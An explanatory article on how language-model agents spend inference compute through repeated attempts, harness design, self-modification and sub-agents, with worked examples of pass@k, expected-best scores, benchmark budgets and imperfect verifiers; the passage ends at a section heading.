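# Spending inference compute on search, self-modification and sub-agents

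## What inference compute is and three ways to spend it

Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation used to run a trained language model. Training compute goes into setting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a text. A developer pays for training once and spreads that cost over all later use, while each answer adds a new inference cost. Raschka (2026) writes in *Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning* that increasing either kind of compute generally improves accuracy, and that increasing both works better still.

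A model reads and writes text in tokens, each a short word or a fragment of a longer one, and tokens are also the usual unit of inference cost. As a rule of thumb, a model with N weights needs about 6N arithmetic operations for each token of training text and about 2N for each token it writes in use. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, use these approximations to work out how much inference a small model can afford before it costs as much as a large one. Let the large model have M times as many weights. It costs M times as much to train and M times as much to run, so the small model can put the whole difference into extra inference. Its inference budget then grows by the factor

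M + 3(M − 1) × (training tokens ÷ inference tokens).

When M = 14, the factor is about 258 for a model that will write 0.16 tokens in use for every token it saw in training, and about 16 for a model that will write 22. Extra inference is therefore a more promising substitute for size when a model is lightly used than when it serves many people. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that cutting training compute tenfold requires roughly 25 times more inference compute, and finds that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens.

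### The parts of a coding agent

Suppose a user reports that a calendar library rejects 29 February 2000 as invalid. The programmer remembered that century years are not leap years but forgot the exception for years divisible by 400. A language model that sees only the bug report can guess at a repair. An agent can do better because it is a language model run in a loop, where it uses tools, sees the results and decides what to do next. It searches the code for the leap-year rule, corrects it and runs the tests. One test still fails because a second file contains its own copy of the rule, so the agent corrects that copy and runs the tests again.

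The model only produces text, such as a request to run the tests. A program called the harness, or scaffold, carries out the request and feeds the output back to the model. It also supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and control loop. Harnesses range from very small to elaborate. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares three of them. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single command-line tool, while Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for searching and editing files, lengthy standing instructions and automatic compression of the history.

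Compression matters because the model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Every command, error message and test log from the loop takes up some of that space. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term "context engineering" for choosing what goes in. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) describes a real bug-fixing run in which a single tool result ran to 26,684 characters. The harness saved the full text and later showed the model 512 characters of it.

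An attempt is one complete run at the task, from bug report to finished repair. A verifier is whatever scores or accepts an attempt. Here it is the library's test suite, but for other tasks it may be a proof checker or another model. Verifiers can be wrong. For example, an agent might try to repair the calendar by treating every fourth year as a leap year, which is correct for 2000 but wrong for 1900. A test suite that never checks 1900 will accept the patch.

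### How one model gets different results

The simplest change is to let the agent work longer. If its budget runs out after the first edit, the second copy of the faulty rule stays in place, though a few thousand more tokens might have been enough to fix it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave six models much larger budgets than published tests usually allow. On 12 problems from FrontierMath, an expert-level mathematics benchmark, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average, with wide variation between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, whose repository tasks resemble the calendar bug, going from about 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points. In AISI's tests on hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points,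 so each further gain of that size took twice as many extra tokens as the last.

Trying again differs from working longer because the new attempt starts clean. A model's output depends partly on chance, so a second run may find a repair that the first one missed. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, had five low-cost models write two programs for each of 100 competition problems and kept whichever passed more of the public examples. Compared with one attempt per problem, this gained 31 correct results across the five models and lost none, at about twice the cost. Retrying this way requires a means of choosing between attempts. When the same models wrote three programs and then picked one themselves, average accuracy fell 8.6 points below that of a single attempt, largely because the picking stage often returned no usable answer.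 Retrying also requires that a failed attempt can be discarded, which is true of a bad patch but not of an email the agent has already sent.

The same model can get different results with a different harness. Lewis ran one small model on 169 real bug-fixing tasks with two harnesses, each time with a context window of 20,480 tokens. The control harness kept the whole history in the window and stopped when it was full. The other shortened old tool results, flagged repeated failing commands and guarded against a few predictable command errors. The model solved 43 tasks with the control harness and 72 with the other. With a window of 262,144 tokens the gap almost disappeared, so much of the gain probably came from letting the model continue where the control runs had to stop.

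That would also explain why Liu and Han found so little effect from swapping mature harnesses. They ran seven models in three commercial or open-source products and, unusually, also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning with nothing changed. But the most expensive harness cost from under 10% more than the cheapest to three or four times as much, depending on the model. Using more tokens doesn't always improve the score. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a case in which one model scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another, and the lower-scoring harness used 65 times as many input tokens.

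Finally, the agent can hand parts of the work to copies of itself. One copy might search the library for other uses of the leap-year rule while another writes tests for 1900 and 2100. Each starts with an empty context window, so a long log that one copy reads doesn't take up space in the other's. But each copy has to be given the information it needs, and the results have to be combined. Anthropic reports building complete applications over several hours with a planner, a generator that writes the code and an evaluator that checks it. Dividing the work does not always help, though. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* that groups of ten agents did worse when one of them assigned the work than when all ten worked as equals and shared notes.

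### The three routes

The baseline is to let a single agent work longer. The other changes correspond to three ways to use inference compute, which differ in what they vary.

Search varies the number and order of attempts. The attempts may be independent, as when ten agents each try to repair the calendar and the test results determine which patch is kept. Alternatively, later attempts may build on earlier ones by starting from the patch that has passed the most tests so far. Neither approach requires changing the model or its harness.

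Self-modification changes the program around the model but leaves the weights fixed. An agent that keeps losing track of its work in long test logs might write itself a tool that prints only the failing tests, and keep the tool for the next bug. Lewis made such changes by hand, but here the agent makes them itself. A related but older theoretical idea is the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite useful. Unlike a search through ten attempts at the calendar bug, which helps only with that bug, finding a better harness takes a lot of compute but then helps with every later task, much as training does.

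Using sub-agents changes how the work is divided. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent launches to do part of a task in a separate context window. The orchestrator is the agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. A team is a looser arrangement in which several agents work on the same task and can read one another's findings, with or without a leader.

*Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) similarly distinguishes methods that use computation within a fixed structure (one line of reasoning, many samples, rounds of revision, a search tree) from methods that learn or optimise the system coordinating the model's calls. In practice, search, self-modification and sub-agents overlap. Wang, Chen and colleagues run many small teams and keep the best team's result, which is search over teams. An agent that rewrites its harness has to test the new version on a batch of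 tasks to determine whether the change helped, and those tests are also attempts. A fair comparison therefore has to count all of this work towards the same compute budget.

### From voting to runs of several days

Machine learning has long combined several models to get a better answer than any one of them gives. Early work with language models did something similar by sampling many answers and taking a majority vote or, for programs, running each one on tests. AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for competition programming, solved close to 0% of problems at the first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million, according to figures quoted by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents. In 2024 Snell and colleagues tested whether extra inference compute could replace a larger model. On competition mathematics from secondary school, they compared a model from Google's PaLM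 2 family, given extra inference compute, with a model about 14 times its size that answered once. The smaller model often did better on easy and medium questions for the same total compute. On the hardest questions extra inference helped very little, and training the larger model was the better use of compute. OpenAI's o1 announcement that year, which included a plot of accuracy rising with both training and inference compute, did much to popularise the idea.

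Researchers then turned to agents, which can use far more computation than a single answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues let each of their agents work for 12 hours. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which contains a proof by an internal system that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years. The run used 10,000 agents and lasted 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026).

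### Three meanings of "gain"

If a new method repairs the calendar and the old one did not, the new method may have solved a task that the old one could not have solved. It may also have done for two dollars what the old method would have done for twenty, if allowed to spend that much. Or it may have done the same work in ten minutes instead of an hour. A single benchmark score does not distinguish between these gains.

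METR's review treats ability as a curve of score against the money, tokens or time spent. One can compare methods by their scores at the same spending, or by how much each spends to reach the same score. A gain in capability, in the strict sense, means that the new method solves a task at some budget and the old one fails at every budget tested. Whether a result counts as a gain therefore depends on which budgets were tested. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If the tests had stopped at 10 million, a harness that completed the attack with 9 million would have looked like a gain in capability, when it might only have reduced the number of tokens needed.

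Rare successes cause the same confusion. A method that solves a task once in a hundred attempts has a 95% chance of failing five times out of five. It would probably solve the task within a few hundred attempts, but if a rival method then succeeds five times out of five, readers may wrongly conclude that the task was impossible before.

McFadyen and colleagues separate reach (which tasks a model can solve at all) from efficiency (how many tokens each solution takes) and reliability (how often the model succeeds on tasks within its reach). When a trustworthy verifier is available, low reliability mainly raises the cost of getting a correct answer. The expected cost is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success, so at one dollar per attempt, raising the success rate from 10% to 50% cuts it from ten dollars to two. Without a verifier, this calculation no longer applies because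 nobody knows which attempt to keep.

The method that uses the fewest tokens can be slower. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared one long chain of reasoning with a vote over several shorter ones produced at the same time. The long chain needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy, but the vote could reach it up to 1.6 times faster. Sometimes the faster option also scores higher for the same number of agent-hours. On one machine-learning task, Wang, Chen and colleagues found that extending an agent's session from 6 hours to 12 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, while two agents sharing notes for 6 hours raised it by 5.4 points.

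Agents spend more on inference when they take on larger tasks, as Greenblatt (2026) points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, so a growing bill does not by itself show that progress comes from spending more on inference. If an agent spends $20 on a repair for which a programmer would charge $100, and $2,000 on a rewrite for which the programmer would charge $10,000, its spending has risen a hundredfold but is still a fifth of the programmer's price. Greenblatt would reserve the term "inference scaling" for gains that come from spending a larger fraction of the human price. In a reply, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that some growth in spending is harmless and some is worrying, but doubted that Greenblatt's distinction quite captures the difference.

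## Measuring what extra compute buys

A baseline is a single agent's score at each level of compute, without search, self-modification or sub-agents. To measure it, an evaluator fixes the model, tools and prompt, chooses how to measure compute, runs the agent at several compute levels and plots score against compute. A more elaborate method is worth using only if it scores above that curve.

One long attempt can replace several shorter ones. The evaluator records how much compute the agent had used when it first produced a correct answer. If that happened after 3 million tokens, the attempt counts as a failure at every smaller budget and as a success at every larger one. McFadyen and colleagues drew their curves this way. The shortcut assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a tighter limit, which may be false. Wang and colleagues, who took 6-hour scores from 12-hour runs,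 point out that an agent with only six hours might pace itself differently.

### Choosing a unit of cost

Tokens are the most common unit, but the totals can mislead. The harness sends the whole history to the model again at every step. If each step of the calendar repair adds 1,000 tokens, the history is 100,000 tokens long after 100 steps, but the model has processed about 5 million in total. Budgets of 10 or 30 million tokens therefore allow less work than they seem to. Tokens also differ in price. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, Wang and colleagues used list prices of $20 per million output tokens, $4 per million new input tokens and $0.40 per million input tokens already in the provider's cache, so an output token costs 50 times as much as a cached one.

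Comparing spending in dollars accounts for that difference, but the result depends on how one sets the price. The same study ran a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on its own hardware. One agent's 12-hour run cost about $18 when priced as a share of the hardware's hourly rate, or between $4 and $29 at list prices for tokens. When each side had a budget equal to the cost of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, the small model won on four of eight tasks under hardware pricing and matched or beat GPT-5.6-sol on six under token pricing.

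Agent-hours, the number of agents times the hours each one works, are easy to hold equal, but agents can use very different numbers of tokens in an hour. Elapsed time matters most to someone waiting for an answer, but it is the same whether one agent or ten work for an hour. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis et al., 2026) plots results against both elapsed time and output tokens, which shows when a method reduces one by increasing the other.

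### Estimating pass@k

When an agent makes several attempts at each task, the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to make five attempts at every task and count the tasks with at least one success, but the result varies a lot from one batch to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave a better estimator. Make n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, and count the s successes. Now imagine drawing k of those attempts at random. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, there are C(n, k) possible draws, and C(n − s, k) of them contain only failures. Hence

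pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) ÷ C(n, k).

If three of ten attempts repair the calendar, pass@1 is 30%. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is about 92%.

Computing 1 − (1 − p)^k from the measured success rate p, which gives 83% here, underestimates pass@k on average. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 50%, so its true pass@2 is 75%, and an evaluator makes only two attempts. Both attempts fail a quarter of the time, exactly one succeeds half the time, and both succeed a quarter of the time. The formula gives 0%, 75% and 100% in these cases, which average to 62.5%, while the estimator gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which average to the true 75%.

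Pass@k has to be calculated for each task and then averaged. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@10 of 50%. An agent that solves every task half the time also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@10 is 99.9%.

The attempts also have to be independent. Ten submissions are not independent if the agent revises its patch after seeing why the last one failed. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises the cruder mistake of using the number of test cases as n. Passing 9 of 10 tests in one attempt doesn't show what would happen in ten attempts.

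### The expected best score

Many tasks have graded scores, such as the speed of a program. Here the counterpart of pass@k is the expected best score of N attempts. Given a pool of L completed runs, Wang and colleagues find the best score in each possible subset of size N and average the results. Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and call them v₁ to v_L. The score vᵢ is the best in a subset when the other N − 1 members all come from the i − 1 runs below it, and there are C(i − 1, N − 1) ways to choose them. The expected best is therefore

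the sum, for i from N to L, of vᵢ × C(i − 1, N − 1) ÷ C(L, N).

If five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, the expected best of one run is their mean, 5.4. Five runs form ten pairs. The score 4 is the best in one pair, 5 in two, 7 in three and 9 in four, so the expected best of two runs is (4 + 10 + 21 + 36) ÷ 10 = 7.1. It is 8.0 for three runs, 8.6 for four and 9 for all five, so each further run adds less than the one before. If every score is 0 or 1, the expected best of k runs is pass@k.

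The last point on such a curve is the highest score in the pool, so a single lucky run can determine it. The estimate for a given N isn't very reliable unless the pool is several times larger than N.

### How many runs are enough

Even pass@1 is noisier than most published scores suggest. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports, using three models and two harnesses. They ran each configuration ten times unchanged, and the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes chance from the model's choice of tokens, did not remove the variation. A reported gain of two or three points from a single run of each method may therefore be luck.

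According to a power analysis summarised in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a gain of two points takes about 9 runs, and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median cost of roughly $800 for running one agent once on eight benchmarks, so nine runs would cost about $7,200.

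### What larger budgets bought

The broadest test of a single agent over many budgets is the AISI study by McFadyen and colleagues. Their main experiment tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks: FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many disciplines) and HealthBench (medical conversations graded against physicians' criteria). They added existing AISI data from two hacking benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were tested on all seven benchmarks.

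All the models worked in the same simple harness, which differed from usual practice in three ways. It allowed a much larger token budget, it used context compaction, in which the model replaces the older part of its history with a summary, whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens, and it let the model resubmit up to 999 times. In half the attempts the model received feedback on whether each submission was correct, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the harness had saved its answer.

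The table gives average gains in percentage points, except for the first HealthBench figure, which is in that benchmark's own points. The last column compares ten short attempts with one long attempt at the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting | Gain from ten short attempts |
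|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

The three gains overlap, so they cannot be added up. The increases in the budget column also differ greatly in size. An increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens is tenfold, but one from 7.3 million to 10 million is only 1.4-fold. Per tenfold increase, the gain is about 12 points on FrontierMath, 9 on Terminal-Bench, 6 on Humanity's Last Exam, 1 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 on HealthBench. Terminal-Bench looks almost flat in the table but is nearly as steep as FrontierMath by this measure. Its usual budget, however, is an estimate converted from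 a time limit.

The gain from extra compute also depends on the starting budget. According to AISI's summary of the work, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. This is compatible with the small gains in the table, because the usual budgets there are already large enough to capture most of the improvement.

Compaction was on in every run, so its effect was not measured separately. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) isolates that effect by testing five compaction methods in one harness, with three models and three long benchmarks. Starting compaction earlier made no measurable difference for the two models with million-token windows, but the model with the smallest window did worse on one benchmark and, less clearly, on another. No method beat the default, a summary that the model writes itself, and methods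 that discarded more lowered some models' scores by up to 20 points. In a coding benchmark, the agent's work stays on disk, so the agent can recover most of what a summary leaves out. Real users also give instructions such as "don't touch the public interface", which compaction dropped in real sessions about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Benchmark curves may therefore overstate how well very long runs perform in real use.

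### Where scores level off

McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as level if, near the largest budget tested, it rises by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points for the last doubling. By this standard, all six models levelled off within the usual budget on HealthBench. On Terminal-Bench, all six were still improving at 10 million tokens, and on AISI's 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six models levelled off before 5 million tokens. There was no clear pattern on SWE-Bench Pro.

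A curve can level off for different reasons. In the simulated network attack described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it got stuck early on, while the much stronger Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. Curves can also level off when agents stop using their budget. The harness ended an attempt when another model judged that three or more submissions in a row were equivalent. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, this rule ended 92% to 100% of the unsuccessful attempts, so few ran out of tokens. Agents might have made better use of the same budget if the harness had pushed them to try a new approach.

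Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it wasn't. The evaluators had removed the multiple-choice questions, which an agent could otherwise have solved by elimination. This kind of feedback is available to a programmer with a good test suite, but usually not to someone working on an open research question.

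### Comparisons that mislead

The proper control for k agents working together is the best of k independent agents with the same model and resources. Comparing the team with a single attempt instead is perhaps the easiest mistake to make. In the machine-learning example given earlier, two agents sharing notes for 6 hours beat one agent working for 12, but the gain came mostly from the second attempt. Wang and colleagues found that the better of two agents that worked for 6 hours without contact averaged 57.6, against 57.4 for the pair that shared notes. Park and colleagues use the independent-agent control throughout. On Terminal-Bench, a pair of communicating agents beat a single attempt but did not beat two independent ones.

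Leaving out cost is misleading in a similar way. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argued that benchmarks that reward only accuracy had led researchers to build needlessly complex agents and to misjudge where the gains came from. Reporting is still poor. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources for the benchmarks they used and found that 69% gave no token limit and 93% gave no cost limit. Readers of those sources can't tell whether a higher score came from a better method or a bigger budget.

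Tuning an agent on the test tasks inflates its score even if the changes do nothing. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good prompts, and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of what Bjarnason and colleagues measured. If scores are normally distributed, the expected best of 20 is 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt will appear about 2.8 points better than average. Running it on new tasks removes this bias. Kapoor and colleagues found that many agent benchmarks held out too few tasks for this, and some held out none. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) avoids the bias by selecting agents on one benchmark and comparing them on others, with the same limit on cost or steps for every agent.

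Another mistake is to read a low score at a small budget as inability. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Small budgets lower scores most on long tasks, since the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models can complete hacking tasks that take a person roughly 2 hours, with an 80% success rate. With 50 million tokens, that task length rises to roughly 14 hours. The trend in task length over the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the choice of budget affects forecasts as well as scores.

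Beyond some point, however, raising the limit makes each success more expensive. The security company Irregular, which collaborated with AISI on the hacking tests, recommends calculating the cost per success at several limits by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. With a very low limit, almost nothing succeeds, so each success is expensive. With a very high one, agents that have already made a fatal mistake keep running, which adds to the cost. The limit with the lowest cost per success lies in between. That limit suits someone buying solutions, but an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do at all has to test higher ones.

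### When nobody can pick the right attempt

pass@k counts a task as solved if a correct attempt exists somewhere among the k. A user gets the benefit only if something can find it. Suppose ten agents each propose a patch for the calendar and one patch is right. With a good test suite the user can run all ten and keep the one that passes. Without one, the user has ten plausible patches, and choosing at random gives the same chance of success as making a single attempt.

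Chen and colleagues measured how large this gap can be. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of 164 short programming problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token solved 44.5%, so this rule captured only about a sixth of the possible improvement. At large k, even guessing can produce a high pass@k. For example, an agent that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has a pass@10 of 99.9%.

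The AISI study's gains from resubmitting rest on the same assumption, because each attempt is scored by its best submission. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission of models that had received no feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct patch kept it. The HealthBench gains are also weakened by grading errors, since the automatic grader typically differed from two stronger graders by 0.24 on a scale where 1 is a perfect answer. Even if these errors cancel on average, as the evaluators argue, keeping the highest of ten grades inflates the score, because that grade is often one that erred upwards.

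A user who relies on every attempt, with no chance to retry, needs pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Its estimator is C(s, k) ÷ C(n, k). For one agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. With five tries, a user of that agent could expect it to fix about half the bugs if a perfect test suite picked out the working patches, but only about a third if there were no way to check them.

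## Making many attempts and choosing one

The simplest form of search makes several independent attempts, such as ten repairs of the calendar bug, and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. This is usually called best-of-N. Each agent starts in its own copy of the library with identical instructions and never sees the others' work.

Chance alone makes the attempts differ, since a small early difference, such as which file an agent opens first, can lead to a different repair. Builders can also add variety on purpose. In *CIPHER*, Heuillet and Peddiraju (2026) had a data-analysis agent write candidate plans for each task and carry out only some of them. Drawing the plans from several different prompts instead of one raised accuracy by 3.4 points on average. Nearly all of that gain came from questions with a checkable answer. Choosing carefully which plans to carry out gained at most 0.4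 points over choosing at random, so it seems better to spend compute on selection once the attempts have produced something to check.

### Coverage

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is right is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds is the task's pass@k, which many papers call coverage. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability 0.1, seven attempts give a coverage of 52% and 22 attempts give 90%. If each succeeds with probability 0.001, it takes 693 attempts to reach 50%.

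In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage, the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt, over long series of attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) summarise the finding in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*: coverage rose predictably as the number of attempts grew by several orders of magnitude. But the formula seems to predict a much more abrupt rise. For a task with p = 0.1, the chance of at least one correct attempt goes from 10% to almost 100% within 100 attempts, while benchmark averages often climb slowly for much longer.

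The difference arises because a benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty. If half the tasks have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.001, an agent given 100 attempts at each task will solve practically all of the easier half and 9.5% of the harder half, or about 55% overall. If every task had the mean probability, 0.0505, it would solve over 99%. With the mixture, average coverage is 5% after one attempt, 33% after ten, 55% after a hundred and 82% after a thousand, so each tenfold increase adds 22 to 28 percentage points. Even with only two kinds of task, coverage is close to a straight line when the number of attempts is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

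Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) gave the general explanation in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* On each task, the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but a small fraction of tasks with an extremely low chance of success per attempt makes the average failure rate fall much more slowly, as a power law. Levi's *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* also reaches a power law, but starts from a statistical model based on memorisation.

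The same mixture of easy and hard tasks affects whether another attempt is worthwhile. At one dollar per attempt, first attempts at tasks from the example cost about $20 per success. After 20 failures, the task is probably one of the hard ones, and the expected cost per success on the next attempt is about $84. After 50 failures, it is about $650. The cost rises because easy tasks tend to be solved earlier, not because the agent gets worse at the task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes this effect in a different setting. Toby Ord had concluded from data on long tasks that an agent's risk of failing falls as a task goes on, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce that pattern even if the risk on each task stayed constant.

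Graded scores also level off as the number of agents grows. On the 12 tasks that Wang and colleagues tested, 20 independent agents achieved between 60% and 94% of the gain from about 100 agents.

### Ways to choose

How much of the coverage a user gets depends on how an attempt is selected. An exact check accepts every correct attempt and rejects every wrong one, so the user gets the full coverage. For example, a formal proof can be checked with a proof checker, and the factors of a large number can be checked by multiplying them.

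For most programmers, the best available check is a software test. As the first section described, the five models that Yang and colleagues tested did badly when each chose among three programs it had written. Across 500 cases, 100 problems for each model, at least one program was right in 457, but the models chose a right one in only 376. The researchers then applied other selection rules to the same programs. Running the few example inputs printed with each problem picked a right program in 453 cases. Keeping the model's choice but taking the first available program whenever it returned no usable choice gave 437, with no extra compute. Using the model only to break ties between programs that did equally well on the examples gave 452, no improvement on the examples alone.

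A majority vote needs no verifier when the answer is short, such as a number or a name. If a question has two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, a vote among three attempts is right 65% of the time, but if the model is right 40% of the time, the vote is right only 35% of the time. With more attempts, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, so it is right only on questions where that answer is right. This is why voting accuracy levels off while coverage keeps rising, as Brown and colleagues observed. Voting also does little for patches, since two correct patches seldom have the same text.

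When neither tests nor voting works, a separately trained scorer can rank the attempts. The scorer's mistakes matter more as the number of attempts grows, because a larger set is more likely to include a wrong attempt that it overrates. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that search guided by such scorers beat repeated sampling at small sample sizes but fell behind at larger ones, because the scorers misranked candidates. The test used small models that are now old.

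The model can also judge its own attempts. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) found that random sampling followed by direct self-checking kept improving as they scaled it up, and lifted Gemini 1.5 Pro past o1-Preview on reasoning problems. On mathematics, Yang and colleagues found that letting the model choose had only a small advantage over voting. With a fallback for failed selections, the model's own choice was right in 186 of 292 cases and a three-way vote in 182. Chance could easily explain that difference, and the vote made the whole procedure 12% to 21% cheaper. One of the models produced a right answer to 38 of 60 problems but chose it for only 30.

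A system can also vote at each step of a run, for example on which button to press on a web page. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) finds that adding the same number of samples at every step soon stops helping. A model acting as arbiter can do better than a simple vote, but it sometimes overrules a choice that nearly all the samples agreed on. How evenly the votes split predicts success, so the paper's method uses the split to decide where to add samples.

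### When the verifier accepts wrong attempts

Most verifiers let some wrong attempts through. Suppose a verifier accepts every right attempt and also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. Among accepted attempts, the share that are right is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f).

If 2% of attempts are right, and the verifier accepts every right attempt and 5% of wrong ones, then out of 1,000 attempts it accepts all 20 right ones and 49 of the 980 wrong ones. Only about 29% of the accepted attempts are right, and making more attempts doesn't change this share. After 100 attempts, at least one has almost certainly passed, but the chance that an accepted attempt is right is still about 29%. To raise that to 90%, the verifier would have to accept no more than about one in 440 wrong attempts.

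The same verifier looks much better on an easier task, where p = 0.5 and about 95% of accepted attempts are right. This probably helps explain why a few printed examples were enough for Yang and colleagues, whose models wrote a correct program on the first attempt 84% of the time on average. A builder who measures a test suite's reliability on easy bugs will overestimate its reliability on hard ones.

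The table shows results for a whole benchmark with the earlier mixture of tasks, half with p = 0.1 and half with p = 0.001. The agent keeps trying until the verifier accepts an attempt or it runs out of attempts. Results are percentages of tasks, first with an exact verifier and then with one that accepts 5% of wrong attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Solved, exact verifier | Right answer returned, imperfect verifier | Wrong answer returned, imperfect verifier |
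|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 33 | 28 | 32 |
| 100 | 55 | 35 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 82 | 35 | 65 |

Going from 10 to 100 attempts raises the share of right answers by about 8 points and the share of wrong answers by about 32. A user who would rather have no patch than a broken one is better off stopping well before 100.

Stroebl and colleagues argue from this that resampling can't raise accuracy past a certain limit, however many attempts are made. Drawing more attempts doesn't lower the chance that an accepted attempt is wrong, and that chance sets the limit. They are arguing against the hope that a weak, cheap model could match a strong one by trying until the tests pass. They find that a model's accuracy on a single attempt is closely related to how often its accepted programs are wrong, as expected from the formula, so the models with the most to gain from resampling also have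 the lowest limits. They add that wrong programs that pass the tests may have other faults, such as poor coding style.

The argument is sound for a fixed verifier, but it doesn't establish how much a better verifier would help. The formula suggests that a better one could help a lot. If each attempt in the first example had to pass two independent checks, each of which accepts 5% of wrong attempts, only 0.25% of wrong attempts would pass both, and 89% of accepted attempts would be right. Independent checks are difficult to get, however. For example, two test suites that both omit the year 1900 will accept the same faulty leap-year rule.

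### Finer checks

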